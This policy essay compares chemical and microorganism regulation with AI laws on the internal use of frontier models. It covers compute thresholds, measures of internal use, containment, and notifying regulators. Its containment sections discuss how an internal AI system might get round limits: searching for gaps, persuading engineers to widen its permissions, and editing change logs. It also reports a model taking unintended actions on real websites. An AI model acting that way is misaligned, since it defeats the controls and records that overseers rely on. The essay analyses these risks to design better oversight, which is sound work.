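A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a model from its size and its data. Multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data, and then multiply by six. An imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens of training data comes out just over the American threshold:

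6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 operations

Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^11 operations per token. One copy writing 50 tokens a second all year uses about 1.3 × 10^21 operations. If the developer runs 100,000 copies, they use about 1.3 × 10^26.

| Copies running for a year | Training compute | Operations used in running them |
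|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

In the second row, the developer uses more computation to run the model than it used to make it, but the figure on which its legal duties depend is unchanged. The estimate is rough and omits the text that the copies read, which can be far longer than what they write. Including that text would increase the absolute difference between the rows but leave the middle column the same.

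Further training adds to the computation counted toward a threshold. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, and the preamble to the EU Act also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer may therefore eventually cross a threshold if it keeps training a model in-house, but not if it only uses the model.

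Legislators had sensible reasons for choosing training compute. It is a single number, developers have to budget for it in advance, and it has tracked capability fairly well. In chemical terms, it is closer to a crude measure of toxicity than to a measure of tonnage. Chemical regulators usually consider both, because they estimate risk from how harmful a substance is and how much of it reaches people. The AI thresholds roughly account for harmfulness but leave out exposure.

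The EU AI Act has something like a quantity limit for products. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk using criteria that include its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model that only its developer uses has at most one business user, however many copies are running.

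The trick with the twelve companies works less well for AI. California counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million test, so splitting a developer into subsidiaries doesn't help. A developer could train twelve models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, using 1.08 × 10^27 in total, without any model crossing the American threshold. But twelve weaker models don't add up to one strong model the way twelve lots of a chemical add up to one big lot, at least not in any simple way.

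OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a different measure of capability that tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's figures in reply on 4 December and discussed the drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Like training compute, it is also the same whether a developer runs one copy of a model or 100,000.

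### Measuring internal use

Limiting internal use requires a way to measure it, and developers have begun to publish such measures. The most detailed are in OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), which groups them into what goes into research, how researchers work and what comes out.

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results also varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing the complex code that serves models to users.

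These numbers help show how far research has moved from people to machines, but they are a poor basis for a quantity limit. An agent that completes 46 of 100 tasks and a fleet that completes 46,000 of 100,000 have the same success rate. The rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and that mix changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from people learning what the agents are good at. A developer could lower its rate by delegating harder work, which a regulator would not want to reward.

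Spending is closer to a measure of quantity. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and Udinmwen reports that the top researchers reached $23,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) had put the median at just over $600 in mid-August, with a tenth of researchers above $7,000. A limit based on the median would miss the heaviest users, so a regulator would want the total. Spending also depends on prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same work would count for half as much, and a model that the company never sells has no price.

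OpenAI also measures the time its agents spend running. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher each day. Running time is easy to picture and doesn't depend on prices, but an hour counts the same even if a software update lets the agent get twice as much done in it. Token counts avoid that problem and are easy to log. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But a wordier model generates more tokens for the same work, and a token from a small model takes much less computation than one from a large model.

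Limiting the total number of operations used to run models would avoid most of these problems, and it is the obvious counterpart to limiting training compute. But it would still treat an agent that tidies up documentation like one that redesigns the training process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead presents a measure of how much AI research and development AI itself performs, along with measures of oversight and the allocation of computing power. On Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a developer whose legal duties depended on such a share would be using its own model to help grade itself.

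IFP, a think tank, would set thresholds on particular activities within automated AI research. Crossing one would give a company an incentive to move computing power to other work, such as serving customers. This is closer to Japan's present rule, which weights the quantity of a chemical by its use. A regulator could go further and count an hour of computation more heavily when an AI agent can start training runs or reach the internet. Japanese officials can base their weights on how chemicals escape in different uses, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, so the weights would be largely guesswork at first.

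Whatever the unit, a limit on each model would have the same flaw as a limit on each company. OpenAI's September post gives a clear example. On 7 August the company restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved some of their work to unrestricted models. That may be good if the other models are safer, but it means a cap on one model does little to limit a company's AI research as a whole.

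A fixed number would also go out of date quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures use by its value at list prices. The median rose from $600 to $2,400 in about two months, which fits a monthly doubling. If that pace continued, a limit set at ten times today's use would last a little over three months. The American low-volume limit for chemicals changed once in its first decade and has stayed at 10,000 kg since. An AI limit would need revision several times a year unless it took a form that dates more slowly, such as a share of the company's total computing power.

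Outsiders would also need to be able to check the figure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain about what much of that evidence meant. Even a limit on total computation would work only if the regulator had a right to see the logs.

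## Containment in place of a quantity limit

A quantity limit works only if the amount stays where the company set it. Genetically engineered microorganisms multiply, so EPA made their research exemption depend on containment instead. Internal AI systems raise a similar problem, because a developer can start new copies in minutes and some systems can start copies themselves.

### Why a small quantity may not stay small

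TSCA covers engineered microorganisms because EPA interprets "chemical substance" to include DNA and the organisms that carry it. EPA treats a microorganism as new if someone has deliberately combined genetic material from different genera (groups of related species). In its 1986 Federal Register notice on the research exemption, EPA said it was considering defining "small quantities" differently for microorganisms because researchers release them into the environment during field tests.

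EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Proposed Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) explains the difficulty. An ordinary chemical that escapes from a test site only becomes more dilute, but a microorganism can reproduce, spread and pass its new genes to other microorganisms, which may then spread them further. If companies could use as much of a new microorganism as their research needed, they could release it in one field test after another before EPA had reviewed it.

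If a single bacterium escapes and its descendants divide once an hour, there will be 2^24 of them, or about 16.8 million, after a day. That assumes unlimited food and space, which most escaped bacteria don't find. EPA therefore concentrated on whether a microorganism would establish itself, meaning form a self-sustaining population. The chance of that depends partly on how many cells escape and how often. A larger number is more likely to include a few that land somewhere suitable, and repeated escapes make it more likely that some arrive in the right season. EPA drew on experience with microorganisms that growers use to control plant diseases. These microorganisms sometimes take hold only if growers apply them in large numbers.

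Containment reduces the number and frequency of escapes. A company can grow as many cells as it likes in the laboratory, as long as few get out alive. EPA acknowledged that a single cell of some microorganisms might be enough to start a population, in which case no quantity is really small. For that case, it offered a second legal argument that contained research could be exempt because it presents no unreasonable risk. It also expected researchers to use much tighter controls for such organisms.

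### Research inside a building

The current text of the 1997 final rule, in eCFR's *Reporting Requirements and Review Processes for Microorganisms* (1997), lets a company do research on a new microorganism without notifying EPA if the work stays inside a "structure", with no deliberate testing elsewhere. A structure is a building or vessel that encloses the microorganism and has features designed to keep it in.

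A technically qualified individual chooses the controls and must consider how well the microorganism would survive outside the laboratory and how it might escape. The rule's list of escape routes covers air, liquids, solid waste, equipment, insects, rodents and people, including cleaners and maintenance staff. Before the work starts, a second person with authority in the organisation must approve the choice in writing. The company keeps the records at the laboratory and sends them to EPA on request. EPA can then order changes, and a company that ignores the order automatically loses the exemption.

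EPA did not expect to use these powers often. In the 1994 proposal, it said it had no plans to review records routinely and would not generally substitute its own judgement for the researcher's. It would issue an order only if the controls were so poor that they presented an unreasonable risk. The exemption is therefore still self-executing, but the company must have a file, signed by a second person, that explains why each control suits the microorganism.

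Some research is exempt even from these conditions. If a federal agency funds the work and requires the researchers to follow the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on engineered DNA, EPA leaves oversight to that agency. A company that follows the same guidelines voluntarily does not get this fuller exemption. EPA's *Microbial Products of Biotechnology; Final Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1997) explains that this is because no other federal agency oversees the company's research. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's voluntary safety framework could help it meet the conditions of an exemption but would not replace them.

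### Experiments outdoors

A company that wants to test a new microorganism outdoors normally sends EPA an experimental release application at least 60 days beforehand. The application describes the site, how close people live to it, how many microorganisms the company will release, and how it will monitor the test and end it in an emergency. EPA can extend the review, and the company must wait for written approval even if the review period ends. EPA refuses permission unless it determines that the experiment will not present an unreasonable risk.

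Approval covers only the experiment the company described, and any significant change needs EPA's agreement. If EPA later finds that the experiment will present an unreasonable risk, the company has 48 hours to carry out EPA's instructions, which may include suspending the experiment. The company can object afterwards.

The rule has a narrow exception for two species of bacteria that live on plant roots and supply the plants with nitrogen. EPA had already reviewed field tests of both. A company can test certain modified strains on up to ten acres if it first certifies that it meets the conditions. EPA hoped to write broader exceptions as it gained experience, but the current text still lists only those two species.

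### The bacteria on the roof

The most instructive dispute over containment arose under pesticide law, a decade before the 1997 rule. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a small company in Oakland, California, wanted to protect strawberries from frost. Some bacteria that live on plants make a protein that ice crystals form around. AGS deleted the gene for this protein from two species and planned to spray the altered bacteria, which it called Frostban, onto strawberry blossoms before ordinary bacteria could settle there.

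In November 1985 EPA approved the experiment, the first permitted release of genetically altered bacteria into the environment. Under the plan described in EPA (1985), workers would spray eight trillion cells in ten litres of water over a fifth of an acre. A strip of bare soil 15 metres wide would surround the plot, and an EPA observer would attend. The agency, which got much of its evidence from the company, was convinced that few bacteria would drift away and that neither strain caused plant disease.

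AGS had already used the bacteria outdoors. *Frosty plants* (2024), an article in Synapse, a student newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the company had injected Frostban into trees on its office roof and tested it in a greenhouse with open windows. AGS officials said they believed the bacteria in the trees were "contained" beneath the bark. EPA disagreed, because the bacteria could leak out with the sap and insects that fed on the sap could spread them.

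The current TSCA research rule would make AGS's argument much harder. A tree on a roof is not a building or vessel designed to keep bacteria in, and the rule lists insects as a possible escape route. A greenhouse can qualify as a structure, but a company would struggle to justify leaving its windows open. In 1985 AGS relied on its own idea of containment, which EPA learned about only after granting the permit.

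EPA also ruled that AGS had intentionally falsified information in its applications. Synapse reports that the company concealed evidence that Frostban might have caused canker, a plant disease, in the rooftop trees. If that is right, the concealment concerned one of the main points on which EPA had declared the field test safe. The broken containment also made the results less useful for predicting what would happen in the field, because the company had not controlled the conditions.

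Accounts of the penalty differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that EPA had suspended the permit and proposed $20,000 in fines. Synapse also gives $20,000, but the Los Angeles Times' later article *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* puts the fine at $13,000. EPA may have settled for less than it proposed.

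The delay probably hurt AGS more than either sum. The company had hoped to spray in December 1985 or January 1986. In February 1987 EPA was about to approve the experiment a second time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Expected Today to Again OK Altered Bacteria Test in State*. *Vor 30 Jahren*, in the German newsletter Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, dates the release to 24 April 1987, near Brentwood, California. The suspended permit was only partly responsible for the delay, because Monterey County, where AGS first planned to spray, had banned such tests. The company had not consulted local officials.

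### The later rule for microbial pesticides

EPA normally lets companies test pesticides on up to ten acres without a permit. In 1984 it began asking for notice of even small outdoor tests if the pesticide was a genetically altered microorganism. EPA's *Microbial Pesticides; Experimental Use Permits and Notifications* (1994) turned a narrower version of this policy into a regulation. A company must notify EPA before a small outdoor test of certain engineered microorganisms, and the agency has up to 90 days to decide whether the test needs a permit.

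Tests in an adequately contained facility need no notice. As under TSCA, the researchers choose the controls, an official of the organisation approves them and the company keeps records. These must include plans for emergency clean-up and for ending the test. The Environmental Defense Fund objected that EPA had not defined "adequate" and that the standard was too vague to protect anyone. EPA answered that suitable containment depends on the microorganism and that researchers could rely on existing guidance, such as the NIH guidelines.

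The rule also exempts microorganisms whose genetic material researchers have only deleted or rearranged, without adding genes from another organism, because similar changes happen in nature. Frostban was a product of gene deletion. Based on EPA's 1985 description of the bacteria, AGS would apparently not have had to notify the agency of its strawberry test under the 1994 rule. If so, EPA came to regard the kind of change AGS had made as fairly safe. Nobody could have known this in 1985 without honest results from tests like the one on the roof.

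### When a number helps

The Environmental Defense Fund's complaint raises the question of whether a regulator should define containment with a number. For research under TSCA, EPA considered limiting how many microorganisms could escape, requiring one of the NIH containment levels for all research, or matching each microorganism to a level. It rejected all three because research microorganisms vary so much, and because every improvement in technology would have required an amendment or a special exception. EPA thought it would have ended up regulating containment standards instead of exempting research.

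EPA did set a numerical standard in its separate rules for commercial production. A manufacturer can avoid a full review if it uses one of 12 listed host organisms, such as baker's yeast, adds only well-understood genes and meets fixed containment standards. EPA doesn't examine each new microorganism made this way, so it specified more in advance. The manufacturer must treat liquid and solid waste so that the number of living cells falls by at least "6 logs", or a factor of a million.

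This standard limits the proportion of cells that survive, but not the total. A thousand-litre vat with a billion cells in each millilitre contains 10^15 cells:

10^15 ÷ 10^6 = 10^9 survivors

The rule would allow a billion living cells to leave the factory, or ten billion from a vat ten times as large. In good conditions, survivors could also make up a million-fold loss in about 20 divisions. EPA accepted the standard because the listed organisms pose little risk. It also found that manufacturers could easily meet the standard, and in the few cases where they had monitored treated waste, they had detected no living cells.

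EPA first proposed that manufacturers reduce microorganisms in exhaust air by 2 logs, or 99%. Manufacturers objected that proving this would require new sampling ports, each of which could contaminate the batch and expose workers. Other commenters thought 99% too lenient and wanted fine filters or incineration. EPA dropped the number, reasoning that most escaping microorganisms would be in the liquid and solid waste, and that drying and ultraviolet light weaken those that reach the air. The current rule requires manufacturers to use features "known to be effective" and to document their use.

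EPA also relaxed its proposed rule on entry, which would have admitted only people critical to the safety or reliability of the work. Manufacturers said this would keep out office staff, customers and school tours, so the final rule requires them only to control access. EPA thought this was enough for low-risk organisms, but the same requirement would be a weak safeguard for something more dangerous.

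EPA's choices suggest that a numerical requirement is useful when a company can take the measurement without creating a new hazard, and when the requirement covers the release route that accounts for most of the danger. In other cases, the agency relied on a description and a paper record.

### Chemicals used up inside the factory

REACH applies a similar idea to intermediates, which are substances a company makes only to turn into other substances. A dye manufacturer might make a reactive chemical in one tank and convert it into dye in the next. If the intermediate never leaves the equipment, except for sampling, REACH does not apply to it. If the company isolates it, for example by storing it in a drum, the one-tonne threshold for registration applies, but the company can submit much less information than usual.

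In the reduced registration, the company identifies the substance and its hazards, briefly describes its use and explains how it controls the risks. It must share the safety data it already has, but generally doesn't have to run new tests. In return, it must keep the intermediate under "strictly controlled conditions", which means that equipment rigorously contains the substance from production to cleaning and waste, and procedures minimise whatever still escapes. When an intermediate travels to another site, REACH also explicitly requires trained and authorised staff, special cleaning procedures and documented supervision. A company that can't meet the conditions must file a full registration.

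These lighter duties apply to an intermediate that stays on site, whatever the quantity. A company making 5,000 tonnes a year can qualify for them if its equipment contains the substance tightly enough. An intermediate shipped to another site needs a basic set of safety data above 1,000 tonnes a year.

Each company declares for itself that its conditions are strict, and ECHA has found weaknesses in some of these declarations. When the agency screened registrations in the years after the first deadline in 2010, some listed uses that didn't turn the substance into another one, so it was not an intermediate. Others claimed strict control but said too little about the equipment and procedures to support the claim. ECHA can demand the missing evidence, but national authorities are responsible for inspecting factories. Although a thin description doesn't prove that anything leaked, it means that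 a company can have lighter duties based on a claim that nobody has checked.

In some ways, REACH's rules for intermediates suit internal AI use better than the research exemption does. A model that writes production code or helps to build its successor resembles an intermediate, since the company uses it to make something else and sells only the result. REACH classes the use of an intermediate as industrial, so the company doesn't have to present it as research. The company must tell the regulator that the substance exists, but it has fewer other duties if it keeps the substance contained.

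The main difference is that making the final product uses up the chemical intermediate, whereas an AI model is unchanged after writing a program and the developer can use it again for something quite different. REACH also sets separate requirements for the finished chemical, while software written by an internal model may get to customers without any review of how the company made it.

### What containment could mean for an AI system

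None of these rules was written for AI, so applying them to it is an extrapolation. For an internal AI system, containment would mainly mean limiting what the system can reach. Four limits seem specific enough for an inspector to check.

| What the system might reach | Condition an inspector could test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | The network blocks every connection except those on a written list | Harm done through an approved connection |
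| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Each key has a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date | Keys that employees have left in files the system can read |
| Code and records | The system cannot change production code, its own instructions or its activity logs without a person's approval | Approvals that staff give without reading the change |
| Training runs and new copies | A named employee approves each request, within a fixed computing budget | Training hidden inside an approved job |

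An inspector could try to open a forbidden connection from inside the system's environment, or compare the list of approved keys with the keys in use. These checks would still take skill, but they avoid some of the problems of measuring internal use in tokens, hours or dollars. The last row comes closest to EPA's original concern about microorganisms, because a system that can start copies or train new models can increase its own quantity.

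The research rule for microorganisms also suggests making one qualified person responsible for choosing the limits and recording why they suit the system. A second person, preferably outside the team that wants to use the system, would approve the limits before work began. A laboratory can settle its controls at the start of an experiment, but an AI system's permissions may change every week, so each significant change would need a new approval.

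EPA's distinction between indoor and outdoor research may be the most useful part of the comparison. AI laws that rely on release draw the line where outsiders gain access to the model, whereas EPA draws it where research leaves the building. By EPA's standard, an internal AI agent with open internet access would count as outdoor research, even if no customer could use it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, so the distinction matters in practice. A law could exempt contained systems as long as developers kept records, and require advance review before a developer gave a system wider access. Developers would reasonably object to waiting 60 days each time an agent needed a new website, so approval would have to cover categories of access.

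A numerical standard would be less useful for AI than for waste from a vat. Bacteria that survive heat treatment do not learn from it, but an AI system whose first thousand attempts fail may try something different, and once it finds a gap it can use it repeatedly. If a developer showed that its controls blocked 999,999 of a million test attempts, that would be little evidence that they could contain a system searching for the one that worked. Tests by skilled people trying to find gaps would be better evidence.

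In the dispute over exhaust air, manufacturers worried that a sampling port would become a new route for contamination. Similarly, an inspector's access to a developer's most sensitive computers could give thieves another way in. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and using its equipment.

### Outputs that have to leave

An AI system that can't affect anything outside its container is of little use, because developers want its code, experimental results and advice. A factory can use bacteria in a sealed vat to make an enzyme, then kill the bacteria and sell the enzyme, which can't grow back into bacteria. No equivalent treatment makes a program harmless while keeping it useful. Code that an AI system writes may later run on other computers with permissions the system never had, and it will carry any mistakes or deliberate flaws with it. Human review and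 automated tests catch some of these problems, but nobody can promise anything like a million-fold reduction. Containment would therefore have to include checks on the system's outputs.

Unlike bacteria, an AI system may also influence decisions about its own containment. It may write the software that controls access, or give an engineer a persuasive reason to widen its permissions. The engineer may agree because the work is late and the request looks sensible, so who can change the limits matters as much as what the limits are. The system should not be able to approve its own requests or edit the record of changes.

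Strict containment would also exclude much of the internal use that developers value most, because a system needs access to the company's code to fix it and must be able to start experiments to do much research. Limits on access would work best for early tests of a new model, when the developer knows least about how it behaves. Once the model is doing daily work with broad permissions, it is no longer contained, and a regulator would need another reason to exempt it.

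## Telling the regulator

A regulator can judge whether a model is still contained, or still in research, only if it knows that the model exists. Chemical laws differ widely in what they require companies to tell regulators. EPA normally hears nothing about research substances, ECHA gets a short filing two weeks before some of the work starts, and a company that wants to run a market trial in the United States has to ask permission. AI laws cover much of the same range, but they mostly require information about the developer and its procedures, which reveals little about particular models.

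### Research that nobody reports

A company using the TSCA research exemption doesn't have to send EPA anything before it starts or after it finishes. EPA may find out about the substance later, if the company files a premanufacture notice, an inspector visits, or the company learns of a danger serious enough to require a substantial-risk report. If the experiment fails and the company abandons the substance, EPA will probably never know it existed.

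This silence has a practical reason. Manufacturers have told EPA that one company may have up to thousands of research substances in small quantities, according to the agency's *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Data Reporting and Recordkeeping* (2025). Most of these substances will presumably never become products, so if each one needed a notice, EPA would spend much of its time handling notices for substances that no longer existed.

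AI developers also train many small models for experiments, and a notice about each would be of little use. But training a model with more than 10^26 operations takes a large share of a company's computing power, so no company has thousands of such models. The argument that there are too many to report is therefore weak for the models that frontier AI laws cover.

### Asking years afterwards

EPA had granted many low-volume exemptions for PFAS, a group of persistent fluorinated chemicals. In December 2019 Congress ordered EPA to collect reports from everyone who had made a PFAS in any year since 2011. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2023) requires these reports for the years 2011 to 2022.

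According to the law firm memorandum *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026), companies must identify each substance and report its uses, the amounts they made, its byproducts, its effects on health and the environment, workers' exposure to it and how they disposed of it. Reporting was expected to cost companies nearly a billion dollars.

The rule had no exemption for research, although EPA's other reporting rules under TSCA generally have one. It offered a shorter form to companies that made less than 10 kg a year of a research substance. NAHB, the trade association of American home builders, explains that these companies could use the form if they did not know, and could not reasonably find out, more than the form required.

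In November 2025 EPA proposed to exempt research after all. The exemption would use TSCA's usual definition of small quantities, which has no fixed limit. EPA reasoned that companies would have little information about these substances, and that what they had would reveal little about how much PFAS was in commerce or who was exposed to it. EPA also cited the burden of reporting. One commenter had warned that research staff would have to search "potentially hundreds of lab notebooks", and some of the burden would fall on small companies, including one that made PFAS for laboratory use and did not normally have to report under TSCA.

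These are decent reasons. If a chemist made two grams of something in 2013 and kept it in a fume hood, searching for the notebook in 2026 is unlikely to protect anyone. But EPA also argued that companies making research PFAS had never needed to report on them and so were unlikely to have the information. That argument is circular, because it justifies a new exemption by the lack of records that an old exemption caused.

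EPA added that it might later ask for data on research chemicals if it found a need. The agency probably wouldn't notice a need unless a company reported a substantial risk or something went visibly wrong.

The agency estimated that the whole package would save industry $786 million to $843 million. This estimate covers more than the cost of reporting on research, because the package also exempts imported products, several kinds of by-products and impurities, and PFAS at concentrations below 0.1%.

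EPA had received no data by November 2025, two years after issuing the rule. Companies were supposed to start reporting in November 2024, but EPA moved the date to July 2025 and then to April 2026, largely because its software for receiving the reports was not ready. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) postponed the start again, to 31 January 2027 at the latest, partly because the agency had to answer nearly 600 individual comments on its proposal and more than 8,500 from letter-writing campaigns. The agency left the decision on the research exemption to a further rule, which it expected to issue well before that date.

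In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the reporting forward. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican who supported it (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). If reporting begins on the last possible day, it will start more than seven years after Congress ordered it, and the oldest data will be about 16 years old.

For AI, a delay of even two or three years would make most of this information useless as a warning. By the time a regulator read about an internal model, the developer might have replaced it several times, and the model might have helped to train each replacement. An AI developer would find this information more easily than a chemical company does, because computers can log which model ran, when and for whom, provided somebody has told the developer in advance to keep the logs.

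### Two weeks' notice

European companies have to send ECHA a PPORD notification before they begin some of their research. ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) sets out the procedure.

The filing has five required parts, each with a rough equivalent for an internal AI model. These equivalents are an extrapolation, since nobody designed the form for software.

| What the company tells ECHA | Nearest equivalent for an internal AI model | Where the comparison is weak |
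|---|---|---|
| Who it is | The developer | Hardly anywhere |
| What the substance is, allowing for likely variations in its composition | The model and the training run that produced it | Further training can change what a model does without changing its name |
| How hazardous the substance is, under the EU's standard classification | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | AI has no standard classification, and a test can miss a capability |
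| How much it expects to make or import that calendar year | How much computation it expects to use in running the model | Use can double within months |
| Names and addresses of the customers taking part in the research | Contractors and outside testers with access | A purely internal model may have none |

The company can add other details, such as how it protects its workers. It also pays a fee, which is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

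ECHA then has two weeks to check that the filing is complete. Staff make sure that every required part is there and that the company has paid, but they don't have to decide whether the substance is safe, or even whether the work is really research. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it and rejects the notification if the company misses it. ECHA gives a complete notification a number and a date, and passes both to the authorities in the countries where the work will take place. The company may start as soon as ECHA confirms that the filing is complete, or after two weeks if it has heard nothing to the contrary.

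At any time during the exemption, ECHA may impose conditions to make sure that only the staff of listed customers handle the substance, that they do so under reasonably controlled conditions, that none of it reaches the general public and that the company collects what is left at the end. ECHA may first ask for more information. If the company doesn't answer in time, ECHA invites national enforcement authorities to act.

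Some of the conditions ECHA can set are only paperwork, such as a written assurance that the public will not get the substance. ECHA can learn much more by requiring regular accounts of how much of the substance the company has made, used, lost and thrown away, backed by shipping and disposal documents. If it identifies a risk, it can limit the quantity, the length of the work or the activities.

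Without such a condition, ECHA's information can go out of date. The company estimates its quantity for the calendar year in which it files. If that estimate or the list of customers changes, under the guidance the company "may choose, if he so wishes" to send an update. A file in its fourth year could therefore still contain the figures from the first. This matters less for a pilot plant, whose equipment limits its output, than it would for an AI model that its developer can copy.

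Even so, ECHA learns from a simple notice that the substance exists, who has it and whom to ask about it. It can then leave most filings alone and examine a few closely. A developer could file a similar notice when it finishes training an internal AI model, which would delay its engineers by two weeks at most.

### A longer exemption for substances that stay in-house

A company can ask to extend a PPORD exemption beyond the first five years. It has to explain what the research has achieved, what it still hopes to achieve, how it will do so and by when. ECHA drafts a decision and sends it to the national authorities for comment, so it recommends that companies apply at least four months before the exemption ends. The extension lasts only as long as the research plan justifies, and normally no more than five years.

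The maximum extension rises to ten years for substances that are used only to develop medicines or that the company doesn't place on the market. The second group is small because ECHA treats any supply to a listed customer as placing the substance on the market. Outside medicine, a company can therefore get the longer extension only if it works alone. A substance that never leaves its maker could go unregistered for 15 years in total.

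This is reasonable for most chemicals. Fewer people handle a substance that stays within one company, they are trained, and the company is responsible for its own waste. Research without customers may also take longer, because nobody is waiting to buy the result.

The same reasoning works badly for AI. Keeping a model in-house removes the danger from malicious customers, but not the other dangers described earlier, and it keeps the model away from outsiders who might notice a problem. If a rule exempted models for longer because they were internal, regulators would give the least scrutiny to some of the models that outsiders know least about.

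The periods are also far too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. A single model is unlikely to stay in use for 15 years, but a developer could try to claim one continuing research programme for a whole family of models, each trained with help from the last. The extension request is the part of the procedure worth copying, because it requires the company to say what it has learned and why it still needs the exemption. AI developers would need to answer those questions after months rather than years.

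### Permission for a market trial

The test-marketing exemption under TSCA requires more than a notice, because the company has to persuade EPA before it can begin. The application must state the planned quantity and number of customers, the maximum number of people who may be exposed to the substance, and how long and by what route they may be exposed. It must also include the health and environmental data the company already has or, if there are none, a discussion of what is known about similar substances.

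The application must also explain how the trial differs from both research and full commercial production. EPA announces the application in the Federal Register and takes public comments before deciding. If EPA approves the trial, it can attach restrictions.

The biggest difference from PPORD is that an American company must show that a market trial presents no unreasonable risk before starting it, while a European company can start its research if ECHA doesn't object. Kwon and Casper give two examples of early government oversight outside chemistry. Drug companies submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can access monitoring data in real time.

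The test-marketing application would be difficult to fill in for an internal AI model. The developer could state how many employees will use the model and how much computing power they may use, but the number of people exposed is harder to define. A worker who handles a chemical is clearly exposed to it, while the people affected by an internal coding model might include everyone who later runs the code, so a developer could honestly enter 400 or 40 million. The application would work better if the developer stated what the model can reach, since the company decides that and can change it.

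### What AI regulators learn, and when

Suppose again that a model finishes training in March. The company's engineers begin to rely on it on 15 April, and customers get access on 15 September. How much would each regulator know on 1 July?

In California, the developer's confidential summaries of internal-use risk are normally due every three months. If the last one went in on 31 March, the next is due at the end of June, about 11 weeks after the engineers began. It may well mention the new model, but the developer only has to summarise its assessments, not list the models in use. Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't get the underlying test data, methods or logs, and that the law provides no independent way to check whether the summary is accurate. A careful developer would probably disclose that the model exists, but a vaguer one might refer only to "our internal models" and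 leave the state to notice the omission.

New York requires similar summaries and adds a register. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. By 1 July New York would know that the developer exists and is covered by the law, which California's law doesn't guarantee. The registration doesn't show how many unreleased models the developer has.

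In the EU, developers that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send a framework describing how they manage serious risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They don't have to submit the detailed report on a particular model, including its capabilities and test results, until they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only inside the company, the Office mainly sees the company's general policy and, later, any serious incidents.

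The AI Act itself may give the regulator earlier notice. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. This could happen before training has finished, so the Commission might hear about the example model in February. This duty is the closest one in these laws to a PPORD notification. But the duty falls only on providers, and the Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market. A developer with no plan to sell the model could therefore argue that it owes no notice. Whether it does depends on the same unsettled question about Recital 97 and purely internal use.

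The federal government's voluntary arrangement comes from an executive order of June 2026, which called for a framework that would give it access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). For the example model, the government would get access on 16 August at the earliest, four months after the engineers began to rely on it. If the company decided never to release the model, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days.

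| Law or scheme | What the regulator receives | Does it reveal an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Probably, if the summary is specific, but the law requires no list of models |
| RAISE Act, New York | Registration of the developer, and quarterly confidential summaries | The register reveals only the developer; a specific summary may reveal the model |
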